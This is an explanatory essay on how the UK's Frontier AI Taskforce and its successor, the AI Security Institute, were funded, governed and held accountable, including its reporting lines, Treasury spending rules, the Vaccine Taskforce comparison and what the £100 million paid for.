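# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce: Funding, Reporting Lines and Governance

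## What the Taskforce was and how a British department is run

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a unit of the British government that recruited AI researchers to examine the risks of the most capable AI systems. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, was renamed in September, and became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November. AISI was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had created in February 2023.

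The Taskforce's place in government was unusual. Most teams in a department consist of career civil servants, and the head of the team answers to a minister through more senior civil servants. The Taskforce had a chair from outside, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, the cabinet minister in charge of DSIT. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government". According to the background note at the end of the same report, the unit "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", with DSIT's most senior official answering for its money. Both descriptions are accurate, since Hogarth's is about whom the unit hired and how fast it worked, while the note's is about who could approve its spending.

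### Names and dates

All of these fall in 2023.

- March: the UK government promised "a new government-industry task force" on AI in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security strategy.
- 24 April: Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, announced an initial £100 million and the name Foundation Model Taskforce in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*.
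- 18 June: ministers named Hogarth as chair in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.
- 7 September: Hogarth published the progress report, and with it the new name, Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 26 October: Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, announced that Britain would establish an AI Safety Institute.
- 2 November: the institute opened on the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with Hogarth still in the chair, as set out in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

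### From building models to testing them

A foundation model is an AI system trained on huge volumes of text, images or other data, which gives it abilities across many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. DSIT's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which accompanied the institute's launch in November, concedes that the term "frontier AI" is contested and extends the institute's remit to narrow, single-purpose systems with a high potential for harm.

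The Taskforce was renamed after its purpose changed. In March the UK government wanted it to advance "sovereign capability" in foundation models, roughly the country's ability to have and use such systems on its own terms, and to advise ministers on where to invest. In April the government emphasised adoption. It expected the first pilots in public services within six months and cited research suggesting that wide use of such models could triple the growth rate of national productivity. Safety was already part of the plan, and Donelan said the Taskforce would prioritise it, but she gave the commercial reason that people and businesses would take up systems they trusted.

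By June the government had a summit to prepare for. It made safety research "a key focus" for the months before the summit and reported that AI companies had agreed to give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. In the September progress report, Hogarth argued that a system approaching human skill at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and that one better at modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats. He also argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework".

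The unit kept its older aims at first. In a written statement of 19 September, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said the new name reflected the unit's role in evaluating risk, but they still tasked it with researching safety, strengthening British AI capability and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector. A week earlier, at the opening hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry, Baroness Harding had asked Hogarth whether he was working on risks rather than opportunities. "No, not at all," he replied. "It is a sequencing challenge." He said the unit would address national security risks first and turn to the opportunities once it had got to grips with those risks.

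They never followed in the Taskforce. Seven weeks after that hearing, DSIT moved the safety research and evaluations into the new institute and kept the other two jobs in the department as policy work. The institute would not be a regulator, and it would not certify models as safe or decide on their release.

Other witnesses at the hearing had doubts about the narrowing. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that releases its models openly, told the Communications and Digital Committee that most uses across the economy would need small models that organisations could adapt, and he wanted public investment there too. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence, since its American counterpart was in the US Department of Defense. His question was fair, because a science and technology ministry was a more obvious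 home for a body meant to spread AI through public services than for one whose first concern was cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Ministers, officials and money

A department is a permanent organisation of civil servants working under a few politicians. The politician in charge, usually called the Secretary of State, sits in the cabinet and has junior ministers below. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025) is the rulebook for the whole system. Under it, the minister in charge sets policy, divides the work among the junior ministers, and chooses which decisions to leave to officials and on what conditions. Ministers can change within months. The Technology Secretary was Donelan in April 2023, Chloe Smith in June and Donelan again by September.

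Officials stay when ministers leave. The most senior official in a department is the permanent secretary, who in DSIT in 2023 was Sarah Munby. A permanent secretary advises the minister, runs the department from day to day and manages its budget. According to *Permanent secretaries*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the cabinet secretary (the country's top civil servant) normally manages permanent secretaries, and ministers have traditionally not dismissed them directly. A permanent secretary therefore serves the minister but does not normally depend on the minister for the job, which matters when the two disagree about money.

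The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, appoints the permanent secretary of each department as its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for whether the department spends its money properly. Ministers still answer to Parliament for whether a policy was wise. The accounting officer signs the accounts, approves major projects before they go ahead, and can expect questions from the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine spending afterwards.

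In May 2023, a month after the £100 million announcement, the UK government (2023) issued guidance that lists four tests for any proposal. Suppose a unit wants £20 million of computing time over four years. The purchase meets the test of regularity if it has a legal basis, Parliament and the Treasury have authorised the money, and it fits the agreed budget. Propriety means high standards of public conduct, which would be in doubt if somebody choosing the supplier owned shares in it. To judge value for money, the accounting officer compares the purchase with the alternatives, including doing nothing, and has to count the benefit to the public purse as a whole, not just to the department. The purchase is feasible if the unit can get the computers running on time with the staff and money it has.

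If a minister wants to go ahead with something that fails one of these tests, the accounting officer must ask for a written instruction, known as a ministerial direction. Once the minister gives it, the official must carry out the decision, and the minister becomes accountable for that spending. The accounting officer therefore can't veto the decision, but overriding the objection is awkward for the minister because the direction formally records that the official had concerns. The Institute for Government (2021) counted an average of fewer than three directions a year in the decade before 2020, and 19 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

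### Treasury controls and the chain of approvals

Even when a minister and a permanent secretary agree to spend money, their department needs a budget, which Parliament votes every year, and the Treasury's consent. The Treasury gives most of its consent in advance, in a delegation letter that lets the department approve spending up to certain limits. Above those limits, the department has to ask. The limits apply to the cost over a project's whole life, so the computing contract above counts as £20 million, not £5 million a year.

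Spending that is novel, contentious or likely to set a precedent elsewhere in the public sector needs explicit Treasury consent, whatever its size. These terms are open to interpretation, and in April 2026 the Treasury sent accounting officers new guidance on how to read them, *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026). A unit doing things no department had done before might need this consent. The Treasury can also require approvals from other parts of government, such as the Cabinet Office's controls on commercial contracts, and a department that skips one is treated as lacking Treasury consent altogether. Similar central controls cover pay.

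What this feels like from inside is the subject of Westgarth, in *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, an essay by a policy researcher who spent a year in government, mostly with DSIT, after the Taskforce's time. By his account anything above about £5 million, a figure that varies by department, is likely to need the agreement of nine people or bodies:

1. the official's own director, and the directors of other teams affected
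2. the director general, one grade below the permanent secretary
3. the minister's special advisers, who are political appointees
4. the minister
5. the permanent secretary
6. sometimes, an investment committee of lawyers, analysts and commercial staff
7. other departments with an interest
8. the Treasury
9. the Prime Minister's office at Number 10

Any of them can stop a proposal or send it back. Westgarth worked on OpenBind, a project to generate data for AI drug discovery, whose backers included a Nobel laureate and the company Isomorphic Labs. Its funding still took months of questions to approve, including why the department had picked the recipients directly instead of holding a competition. Westgarth writes with frustration, but he grants that some of the scrutiny improved the project's governance, and that a state with limited money has good reason to make people argue for it.

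In June 2023 the UK government promised that the Taskforce would have the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Delegated authority is permission to take decisions, or to spend up to a limit, without asking each higher body every time. The government could not grant this authority through a press release alone, because only a body that holds a power can delegate it. For spending, the Treasury delegates to the department, which can then delegate to the Taskforce.

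### A unit, an agency and a statutory body

A public organisation's freedom also depends on its legal form. The simplest form is a unit inside a department, which has a name, a budget and a head but no legal existence of its own. The Taskforce was a unit of this kind, so when it hired a researcher or signed a contract, the department was legally the employer or buyer.

The UK government's *Public bodies reform* says an executive agency is "administratively distinct, but legally remains a part of" its department, and gives the Met Office and the driver licensing agency DVLA as examples. The practical difference is financial, since the permanent secretary normally appoints the agency's chief as an accounting officer in his or her own right, an appointment Hogarth did not have.

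A statutory body is one created by an Act of Parliament. Most are what the civil service calls non-departmental public bodies, which usually have a separate legal personality, according to the chart in the UK government's *Executive Agencies Guidance*. They can sign contracts and employ people in their own name, and ministers have less day-to-day control over them.

Setting up an independent body takes time. Anyone proposing a new agency or public body must submit a fully costed business case to the Cabinet Office and, where appropriate, the Treasury, and the UK government's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies* warns applicants not to assume that ministers there will agree. A new public body also needs legislation to give it powers before it can start work. The government could hardly have waited for an Act with a summit due in November. A unit within a department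 needed neither this approval nor legislation, so ministers could announce it in April and have researchers at work by the summer.

What ministers can set up by announcement they can also rename, divide or move by announcement. DSIT turned the Taskforce into AISI in a single day in November 2023, with a policy paper and no new law. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records. (The "AI Taskforce" that he created at the same time is a different body.)

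### DSIT in the summer of 2023

The Taskforce sat within DSIT, a department almost as new as the Taskforce itself. Sunak had assembled DSIT from parts of the business and energy ministry and the culture and digital ministry, and added the Government Office for Science and a science strategy office. Dunlop (2026), in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, defends that decision as a rare well-planned reorganisation, but accepts that DSIT at first "struggled to exercise clout across government". During that period it took on the Taskforce, which the Prime Minister cared about and which needed the Treasury's consent.

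DSIT also had very few people who knew the subject. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report, Hogarth wrote that the department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants when he arrived in June, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had been recruited by Donelan and had paused his PhD to join in April.

The figure was partly meant to attract recruits, and it counts only DSIT's own staff. Lawrence told the Communications and Digital Committee that he felt "a little annoyed" by talk of missing expertise, having worked with government for seven years himself. He pointed to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, and to two publicly funded research hubs of £30 million each. He thought these had been neglected because the department was new and its people were still settling in. The two men were talking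 about different kinds of expertise, since the state had academics it could consult but hardly anyone on its payroll who could test a new model.

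## Who the Taskforce answered to

When ministers named Hogarth as chair, the UK government described him as "reporting directly to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary". An outsider could take this to mean that Sunak was Hogarth's boss and could approve his spending. It need not mean either, because "reporting" can refer to several relations:

- Access: a person can take problems and requests to a decision-maker without going through layers of officials.
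- Line management: somebody sets a person's objectives, judges the work and can end the appointment.
- Accountability for money: somebody has to explain to Parliament what the department spent and why.

For an ordinary team leader in DSIT, all of these went through a single chain of civil servants to Munby, the permanent secretary. Hogarth was not part of that chain, but the officials who ran his unit day to day were.

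### The chair, the officials and the advisers

Hogarth clearly had access to senior ministers. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce described him as reporting "jointly" to Sunak and the Technology Secretary, but neither that description nor the June announcement covers who would judge his work or who could remove him. It is also unclear whose view counted if the two disagreed about the unit's priorities, though presumably it was Sunak's, since a Prime Minister appoints and dismisses cabinet ministers.

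Chloe Smith was Technology Secretary when Hogarth started the job, and Donelan took over from her within his first three months. Munby, the other person he reported to, stayed throughout.

Ollie Ilott led the Taskforce's civil servants as its director. He came from Downing Street, where he had run the domestic policy side of the Prime Minister's private office. Earlier he had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team and worked on Brexit. A director in a department normally answers to a director general, who answers to the permanent secretary, so Ilott's line management would have led to Munby. But he also knew how Sunak's office worked and who decided what reached the Prime Minister. Hogarth thanked Sunak for letting Ilott move to the Taskforce.

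The Taskforce's expert advisory board could advise Hogarth but was outside the chain of command, and his progress report mentioned no authority over contracts or staff. Its first seven members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a former chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, and three senior national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, had his own line to Sunak as one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit. He also chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds speculative research.

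Munby was responsible for the money as accounting officer, and DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament. Donelan and Munby were therefore the witnesses in December 2023 when the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked when the new institute would be fully running and how many people worked on AI (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Munby said about 120 people worked in dedicated AI teams, in a department of just over 2,000, and Donelan described the institute as "a part of the Department". Hogarth had appeared before a Lords committee in September, but as an expert on language models and their risks, not to defend a set of accounts.

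### If the accounting officer objects

Suppose that in October 2023 Hogarth wants to sign a £5 million contract with a company that tests AI models. He takes the idea to Sunak, who likes it. Munby thinks the price is too high.

Neither Sunak's approval nor Hogarth's allows DSIT to spend the money. If Munby merely thinks the contract is a poor idea, she can say so, but Donelan, the minister in charge of the department, may overrule her because ministers decide policy. If Munby concludes that the contract fails one of the accounting officer's tests, in this case value for money, she must ask Donelan for a written direction. Sunak can press Donelan to sign it and could replace her if she refused, but the signature and the responsibility for the spending would be hers.

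Ministers do use directions. In 2020 the Business Secretary overruled value-for-money concerns about several coronavirus schemes, according to Civil Service World's *Business secretary overrules value-for-money concerns with ministerial directions for coronavirus schemes*, and ministers across government issued 11 directions in two months. However, a direction would settle the dispute only within DSIT. The Treasury would also have to approve the contract if it were novel or contentious.

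Hogarth's access to the Prime Minister would matter at every stage of this. An official who knows that the Prime Minister wants a contract will look harder for an acceptable version of it, and a call from Number 10 can shorten a wait at the Treasury. But Hogarth could only influence the people who made the decision, because he had no power to make it himself.

### Delegated authority and the ordinary rules

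In June the UK government promised the Taskforce both access and the "delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which implied that Hogarth and his team could make some decisions themselves. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce said it played by the same rules as everybody else in government, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

Neither document contains terms of reference or a spending limit, so it is unclear from them how much spending, if any, Hogarth or Ilott could approve without asking anyone. The two statements are compatible if DSIT delegated some of its own spending authority to the unit, since the ordinary rules include such delegation, but they conflict if the June promise meant freedom from the department's approvals. Which reading is right depends largely on what the Vaccine Taskforce had been allowed to do.

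### The argument from the Vaccine Taskforce

Ministers never set out in full why a body that bought vaccines was a good model for one that would test AI. Their case seems to need three premises:

1. The Vaccine Taskforce had unusual authority to make its own decisions.
2. That authority helped it to succeed.
3. Evaluating AI is similar enough to buying vaccines for the same arrangement to work.

The best evidence on the Vaccine Taskforce's authority is *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The Vaccine Taskforce sat in the business department, and in September 2020 the Treasury and the Cabinet Office raised that department's spending limits. The department also shortened its own procedures.

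| | Normal rules in the business department | Rules for Vaccine Taskforce investments |
|---|---|---|
| A director general can approve | up to £20 million | up to £50 million |
| A committee of officials and the relevant ministers can approve | up to £70 million | up to £150 million |
| Larger investments go to | the committee, the Treasury and the relevant ministers | the committee and a panel of ministers from four departments |
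| The Cabinet Office must also approve commercial deals | above £10 million | above £50 million |
| Typical time for a decision | four weeks | seven to nine days |
| Novel or contentious investments | need Treasury approval at any value | need Treasury approval at any value |

These were large changes, but the new limits belonged to the department and its senior officials. The chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, was not given a budget to spend as she chose. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she said that she made deals through the civil service, ministers took the large spending decisions and the Business Secretary was accountable to Parliament. Every investment still needed a full business case and a full accounting officer assessment. Under the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Vaccines Taskforce Ministerial Panel Draft Terms of Reference* (2025), the ministers' panel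 would look again at any deal that the negotiators changed after approval, even if they were only buying extra doses.

The Vaccine Taskforce's reporting lines were also split. The National Audit Office found that Bingham reported directly to the Prime Minister and was not accountable to the business or health department. The programme's senior responsible owner, the official responsible for its performance, reported to the business department's accounting officer. By December 2020 that was Sarah Munby, who signed a letter to MPs with her health department counterpart, Wormald, the week before the first vaccinations. In 2023 Munby had to hold Hogarth's unit to the ordinary rules, the same job she had done for the Vaccine Taskforce, which ministers were citing as his model.

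One could object that this is too legalistic, since a decision in eight days instead of four weeks is a real gain when other countries are bidding for the same doses, whoever formally takes it. The auditors also found that Treasury and Cabinet Office officials on the new investment panel could approve spending for their departments on the spot, which saved a round of separate requests. So the premise is true if "delegated authority" means higher limits and faster approvals, but not if it means that the chair could spend without the department. On the first meaning, the June and September statements hardly conflict. A week before Hogarth's report, the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) had stated that the Vaccine Taskforce's formal accountability "was through the usual Civil Service procedures".

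Bingham had wanted quick decisions and a dedicated budget from the start. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that she had not worked with government before but knew it was "incredibly slow", particularly at signing off money. In its own 2020 account, the UK Vaccine Taskforce likewise listed a ring-fenced budget and a dedicated route to ministers among the conditions for success.

The higher limits cannot explain how Britain secured early access to vaccines, because they took effect only in September 2020. Britain had struck five of its seven original vaccine deals between May and August, including those for the Oxford-AstraZeneca and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines. Some of these were outline agreements that became contracts later, so the new limits may have helped to complete them.

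The Vaccine Taskforce's success also had many other causes, surely including luck. In July 2020 the Treasury agreed a £5.2 billion programme. The Taskforce's specialists had put the chance that any one candidate would prove safe and effective at 5% to 10%, so it bought several, using different technologies, knowing that some would fail. The National Audit Office's later report, *The roll-out of the COVID-19 vaccine in England*, credits this early buying and a clear strategy. The UK government review lists swift decision-making as one cause of success, along with the recruitment of industry experts, close work with suppliers and the Prime Minister's involvement.

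Still, a slow approvals process tends to block a strategy of buying several products in the expectation that some will be useless, because each purchase looks like bad value on its own. Somebody has to be willing to judge the purchases together, and ministers and officials who met often and understood the strategy could do that. Quick approvals probably helped, though neither the audits nor the review can separate their effect from that of the money and the expertise.

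The two jobs were alike in some ways. Both needed specialists whom the civil service did not employ, both had a deadline, and in both the government had to act before it knew which approach would work. Hogarth's deadline was a summit in November, and the department had started with one frontier AI researcher.

The Vaccine Taskforce was a customer with billions of pounds, dealing with companies that wanted to sell. A spending limit could easily delay its work, since individual contracts could exceed £150 million, more than the AI Taskforce's entire initial budget of £100 million. The AI Taskforce most needed AI companies to give it access to their models, including unreleased ones, and they had no pressing commercial reason to do so. Testing models is also more like the work of the medicines regulator, which decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective enough to use, than like buying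 doses. But AI companies did not need the Taskforce's approval to sell their products, whereas vaccine makers need the regulator's.

AISI still has no legal power to make companies share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, and depends on their goodwill. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Prime Minister faced questions about it in the Commons.

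Political access may have been worth more to the Taskforce than money. Company heads who might ignore a civil servant will usually take a call from a Prime Minister, and in the September 2023 progress report Hogarth pointed to the access that Sunak had announced from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. If access did matter more, then the chair's line to the Prime Minister was a more useful feature to copy from the Vaccine Taskforce than the extra spending authority, which had sounded like the bolder half of the June promise.

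### From DSIT to the Cabinet Office

The arrangement continued under AISI, which stayed in DSIT for more than two and a half years while the department's ministers answered for it. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary in 2025, promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about the institute's work. AISI also had a personal link to the Prime Minister through Jade Leung, who was both his adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She then stepped back from both posts to become the institute's vice-chair.

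By then Burnham had abolished DSIT. In July 2026 the UK government argued that technology and innovation were not separate sectors of the economy, and that DSIT's functions would do more good in departments closer to the industries and services they were meant to change. It moved AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. The government said it made these moves to speed up the civil service's adoption of AI. That had little to do with testing models for dangerous capabilities, so AISI seems to have moved mainly because the rest of AI policy did.

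Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, called the change a mistake. She argued that reorganisations take money and attention, and that DSIT had only just recovered from being set up. She also thought the new arrangement split up work that DSIT had brought together. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works across two departments, and neither contains the Government Digital Service, which builds and oversees the state's digital services. She did not expect much from the move to the centre of government, because the Service had struggled to modernise public services when it was in the Cabinet Office. If DSIT lacked influence, she argued, Burnham could have given it more backing.

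Two days after abolishing DSIT, Burnham created the new AI Taskforce, with Patrick Vallance as chair. Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and chaired the Vaccine Taskforce's expert advisory board. The new unit is meant to improve public services and promote growth, two jobs that Hogarth put off in 2023 while he dealt with safety. Its reporting lines are clearer than his were. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, and the unit reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. In the same announcement, ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce, as proof of what a unit with "clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could do. Bingham reported to the Prime Minister, but the Business Secretary was accountable for the Vaccine Taskforce's money.

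AISI is separate from this unit, and its position is harder to describe. By the ordinary rule, the Cabinet Office's accounting officer should now answer for its spending. In September the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee put its questions about AI safety to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Byrne, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote directly to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. In the letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), he complained that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. He copied the letter to Narayan.

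The clearest evidence of AISI's access is a letter its two directors sent directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the committee of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and his office published the letter. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. In those passages, the directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there were signs this was speeding up development. They believed AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed that they were very uncertain.

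Burnham used the warning to introduce four principles for an international discussion of AI safety, including independent checks on developers. He also told the MPs that he had taken considerable advice beforehand and had been talking to AI companies and other leaders, so the letter was probably part of a prepared announcement rather than a sudden alarm. Two officials had still warned the Prime Minister without going through a departmental minister, and he had repeated their warning to Parliament within a day. The passages he read out do not say whether they could also sign a £5 million contract without asking anybody.

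## The £100 million: what was promised and what was spent

A department's budget is what it may spend in one financial year, from April to March, so the Taskforce's £100 million was not a balance that Hogarth's team could draw on until it ran out. Ministers can announce a sum on any day and need not say how many years it covers. Actual spending, which the accounts call outturn, becomes public only when the department publishes its accounts, months after the year ends.

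Budgeted and actual spending can differ a lot. According to DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024), the department had a budget of £13.7 billion in the year of the Taskforce and spent £13.1 billion. The gap was almost £600 million, nearly six times the £100 million that ministers had announced for the Taskforce.

Ministers announced the £100 million as "initial start-up funding" in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, and a junior minister, Scully (2023), repeated the phrase to Parliament a month later in *Artificial Intelligence*. Neither statement gives a budget for any particular year.

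### What the money was for

In April the government expected the Taskforce to invest in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", but it did not define the infrastructure. Procurement meant buying AI systems for public services, which ministers hoped would bring work to British companies. The promised pilots were due by late October. In May Scully added that the money would support model development, and that the Taskforce would probably concentrate on uses in national security and in public services, including healthcare.

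By September the emphasis had changed. When a member of the Lords asked how the government was helping the Taskforce to build safe frontier models, the minister, Camrose, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Taskforce was not competing with the AI companies to build them.

At the Communications and Digital Committee hearing on 12 September, Baroness Harding asked Hogarth how he intended to use the £100 million. He said the money was going "primarily on recruiting expert AI researchers into government". She remarked that £100 million would pay for quite a lot of them, and he said he had ten. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, then asked whether it was all going on salaries. Hogarth answered that he was describing only the first 11 weeks, and that nobody could assess the risk a model posed to cybersecurity without people who knew how to adapt such models.

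This may not have been a change of plan, because the Taskforce needed to hire people who understood AI systems before it could choose any for hospitals. Some planning had also begun. Lawrence told the same hearing that he had chaired a group for DSIT that gave the Taskforce ideas, including some that involved working closely with call centres that deal with the public.

But there is no sign that the Taskforce launched a pilot. When it became AISI in November, DSIT kept the policy work of finding public sector uses for AI. In December Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023) that the Cabinet Office and Number 10 had set up a unit to look at AI in public services, and that DSIT would support it with expertise. DSIT's accounts likewise list an Incubator for AI, led by the Cabinet Office and Number 10. DSIT's *Performance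 report* for 2024–25 describes a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 20,000 users across government, and a £42 million fund for three projects called Frontier AI Exemplars. These came long after the deadline and were not the Taskforce's work.

### How long it was meant to last

Lawrence told the Communications and Digital Committee that the £100 million was an investment "over five years". He was speaking for himself, not the government, which does not seem to have published a timeframe for the funding.

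The policy paper that launched AISI gives the best official clue to how many years the £100 million was meant to cover. DSIT promised AISI the same amount every year until the end of the decade as the Taskforce was due to receive in 2024–25, so the Taskforce must have had funding planned for at least a second year. If Lawrence was right that the money was for five years, it would have averaged £20 million a year and lasted until spring 2028. DSIT's promise would then have added only about two years of funding, which would have been modest for something announced as a long-term commitment. If the money was for two years, it averaged £50 million a year, much closer to the £60 million or so a year that AISI has had since.

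Two years therefore fits better than five, but this is still a guess. Lawrence had worked with the government on AI for years and may have known of a plan that later changed.

### What DSIT spent

There appears to be no published figure for the Taskforce's own spending. The summary in DSIT's 2023–24 accounts groups the core department's spending under broad headings, the largest being Science and Research at £1,960.4 million. The Taskforce's spending presumably came under that heading, because the department treated AISI's funding as part of the research and development budget. Even the full £100 million, if spent in one year, would have been only about 5% of the Science and Research total.

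The estimates, the documents in which a department asks Parliament for money, have the same drawback. In DSIT's memorandum on its 2025–26 estimate, for instance, the Science and Research heading also covers £141 million for the satellite company Eutelsat, so the spending of a unit that costs tens of millions cannot be identified.

In 2023–24, DSIT underspent its capital budget, which includes research and development, by £244.5 million. It attributed £236.1 million of this to three items: a Met Office supercomputer, a programme called the Diversification Strategy, and a scheme to guarantee research grants while Britain was outside the EU's Horizon programme. A large underspend by the Taskforce would probably have been listed too. But the underspend is measured against that year's budget, not the sum announced in April, so the Taskforce could have spent its whole budget and still have used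 only a fraction of the £100 million.

A separate line for the year wouldn't show how much the Taskforce itself spent either, because it became AISI seven months into the financial year and a single annual figure would cover both.

The costs of some related activities are public. The two-day Bletchley summit cost DSIT £27.7 million, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The response does not identify which budget this came from, so it cannot simply be subtracted from the £100 million. AISI later set aside £8.5 million for grants to outside researchers. The first £4 million was for around 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

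### How many researchers £100 million would buy

Baroness Harding's remark can be checked against the pay AISI later offered its researchers, which was up to £145,000 a year. With an employer's pension contribution of about £19,900, a researcher on the maximum would cost about £164,900 a year.

£100,000,000 ÷ £164,900 ≈ 606

The money would pay roughly 600 people for one year. It would last 60 years for a team of ten, costing about £1.6 million a year, or 20 years for a team of 30, costing just under £5 million a year. The AI Security Institute's technical team passed 30 people only in the spring of 2024, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*.

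The calculation leaves out costs such as employer's national insurance, offices, recruitment, computing and the civil servants who worked alongside the researchers. Even if these doubled the cost of each researcher, there would still be enough money for a team of 30 for ten years.

At the same rate, pay and pensions for all ten researchers would have come to about £350,000 for the 11 weeks from Hogarth's first day to the hearing, or about a third of one per cent of the £100 million. He would have spent less than that, because they had not all started on his first day. Hogarth could therefore have answered the Lords accurately about the spending so far while revealing almost nothing about the £100 million. Most of that money had to be for later years or for things other than salaries, such as computing, contracts or grants.

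### The £900 million for computing

Computing is one of the largest costs in AI, and the government had a separate fund for it. In the March 2023 Budget it had promised around £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second, and the AI Research Resource, a set of computers for AI researchers. In April the government said explicitly that the Taskforce's £100 million came on top of this.

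The Taskforce had a say in how the government used the computing money but did not hold it. It was meant to help ensure that the government invested the money "strategically", in ways that strengthened Britain's capability in foundation models. In its summary of the Taskforce's second progress report, the trade association techUK (2024) noted that the Taskforce had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that forms part of the AI Research Resource.

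DSIT promised AISI priority access to the AI Research Resource, so that it would not have to buy comparable machines. These machines were not ready in time for the Taskforce. In December 2023, a month after the Taskforce was renamed, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a machine in Cambridge was still a few weeks away and that the one in Bristol would follow in the summer. The Taskforce had to get any computing it needed before the summit from somewhere else, possibly paid for from the £100 million.

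Donelan also told the MPs that the Edinburgh exascale programme was worth £900 million and listed the AI Research Resource separately, although in April the £900 million had covered both. In the June 2025 Spending Review, a new government pledged up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### Whether it was a lot of money

Lawrence told the Communications and Digital Committee that he was "a little nervous about all this attention on quite a small investment". He compared it with the budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, which he put at about £7 billion a year. The actual figure was higher in 2023–24, when UKRI spent £9.6 billion, according to DSIT's accounts. If the £100 million were spread over five years, as he assumed, the Taskforce would have received about 0.2% of UKRI's spending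 each year.

Other technologies had also been promised much more money. The accounts list £2.5 billion for quantum technologies and £2 billion for engineering biology. PublicTechnology's *Government has spent 2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023) reports a minister's figure of £2.5 billion for public spending on AI as a whole over ten years. The £100 million was 4% of that.

Lawrence objected that a new unit was taking attention from research the state already funded. He mainly wanted the government to think harder about how to direct the billions in the ordinary research budget, rather than to spend more. His complaint is reasonable, although university research grants would not have given DSIT its own staff to test unreleased models before November.

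In the paper launching AISI, DSIT claimed that with the £100 million Britain was "providing more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". Donelan made much the same claim three times in her December evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Neither the paper nor her evidence included figures for other countries.

The claim was plausible at the time, because hardly any other government had a body doing this work. Donelan told the MPs that the EU's equivalent would not be fully functional for two or three years. But she was comparing other countries' efforts with an announced total for an unstated period, most of which Britain could not yet have spent. The claim also depends on counting only safety funding. Brooks of Stability AI had told the Lords in September that France was putting €40 million into open-source AI and €500 million into wider innovation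 in language models. That is far more than £100 million, but by his description none of it was for safety. Donelan and Lawrence could both be right, because £100 million could be small for a science budget and still be more than any other government was spending on AI safety.

### AISI's budgets since 2023

In November 2023, DSIT committed to funding AISI over the long term, but the policy paper did not state the annual amount. AISI would also have to show that it still needed that level of funding.

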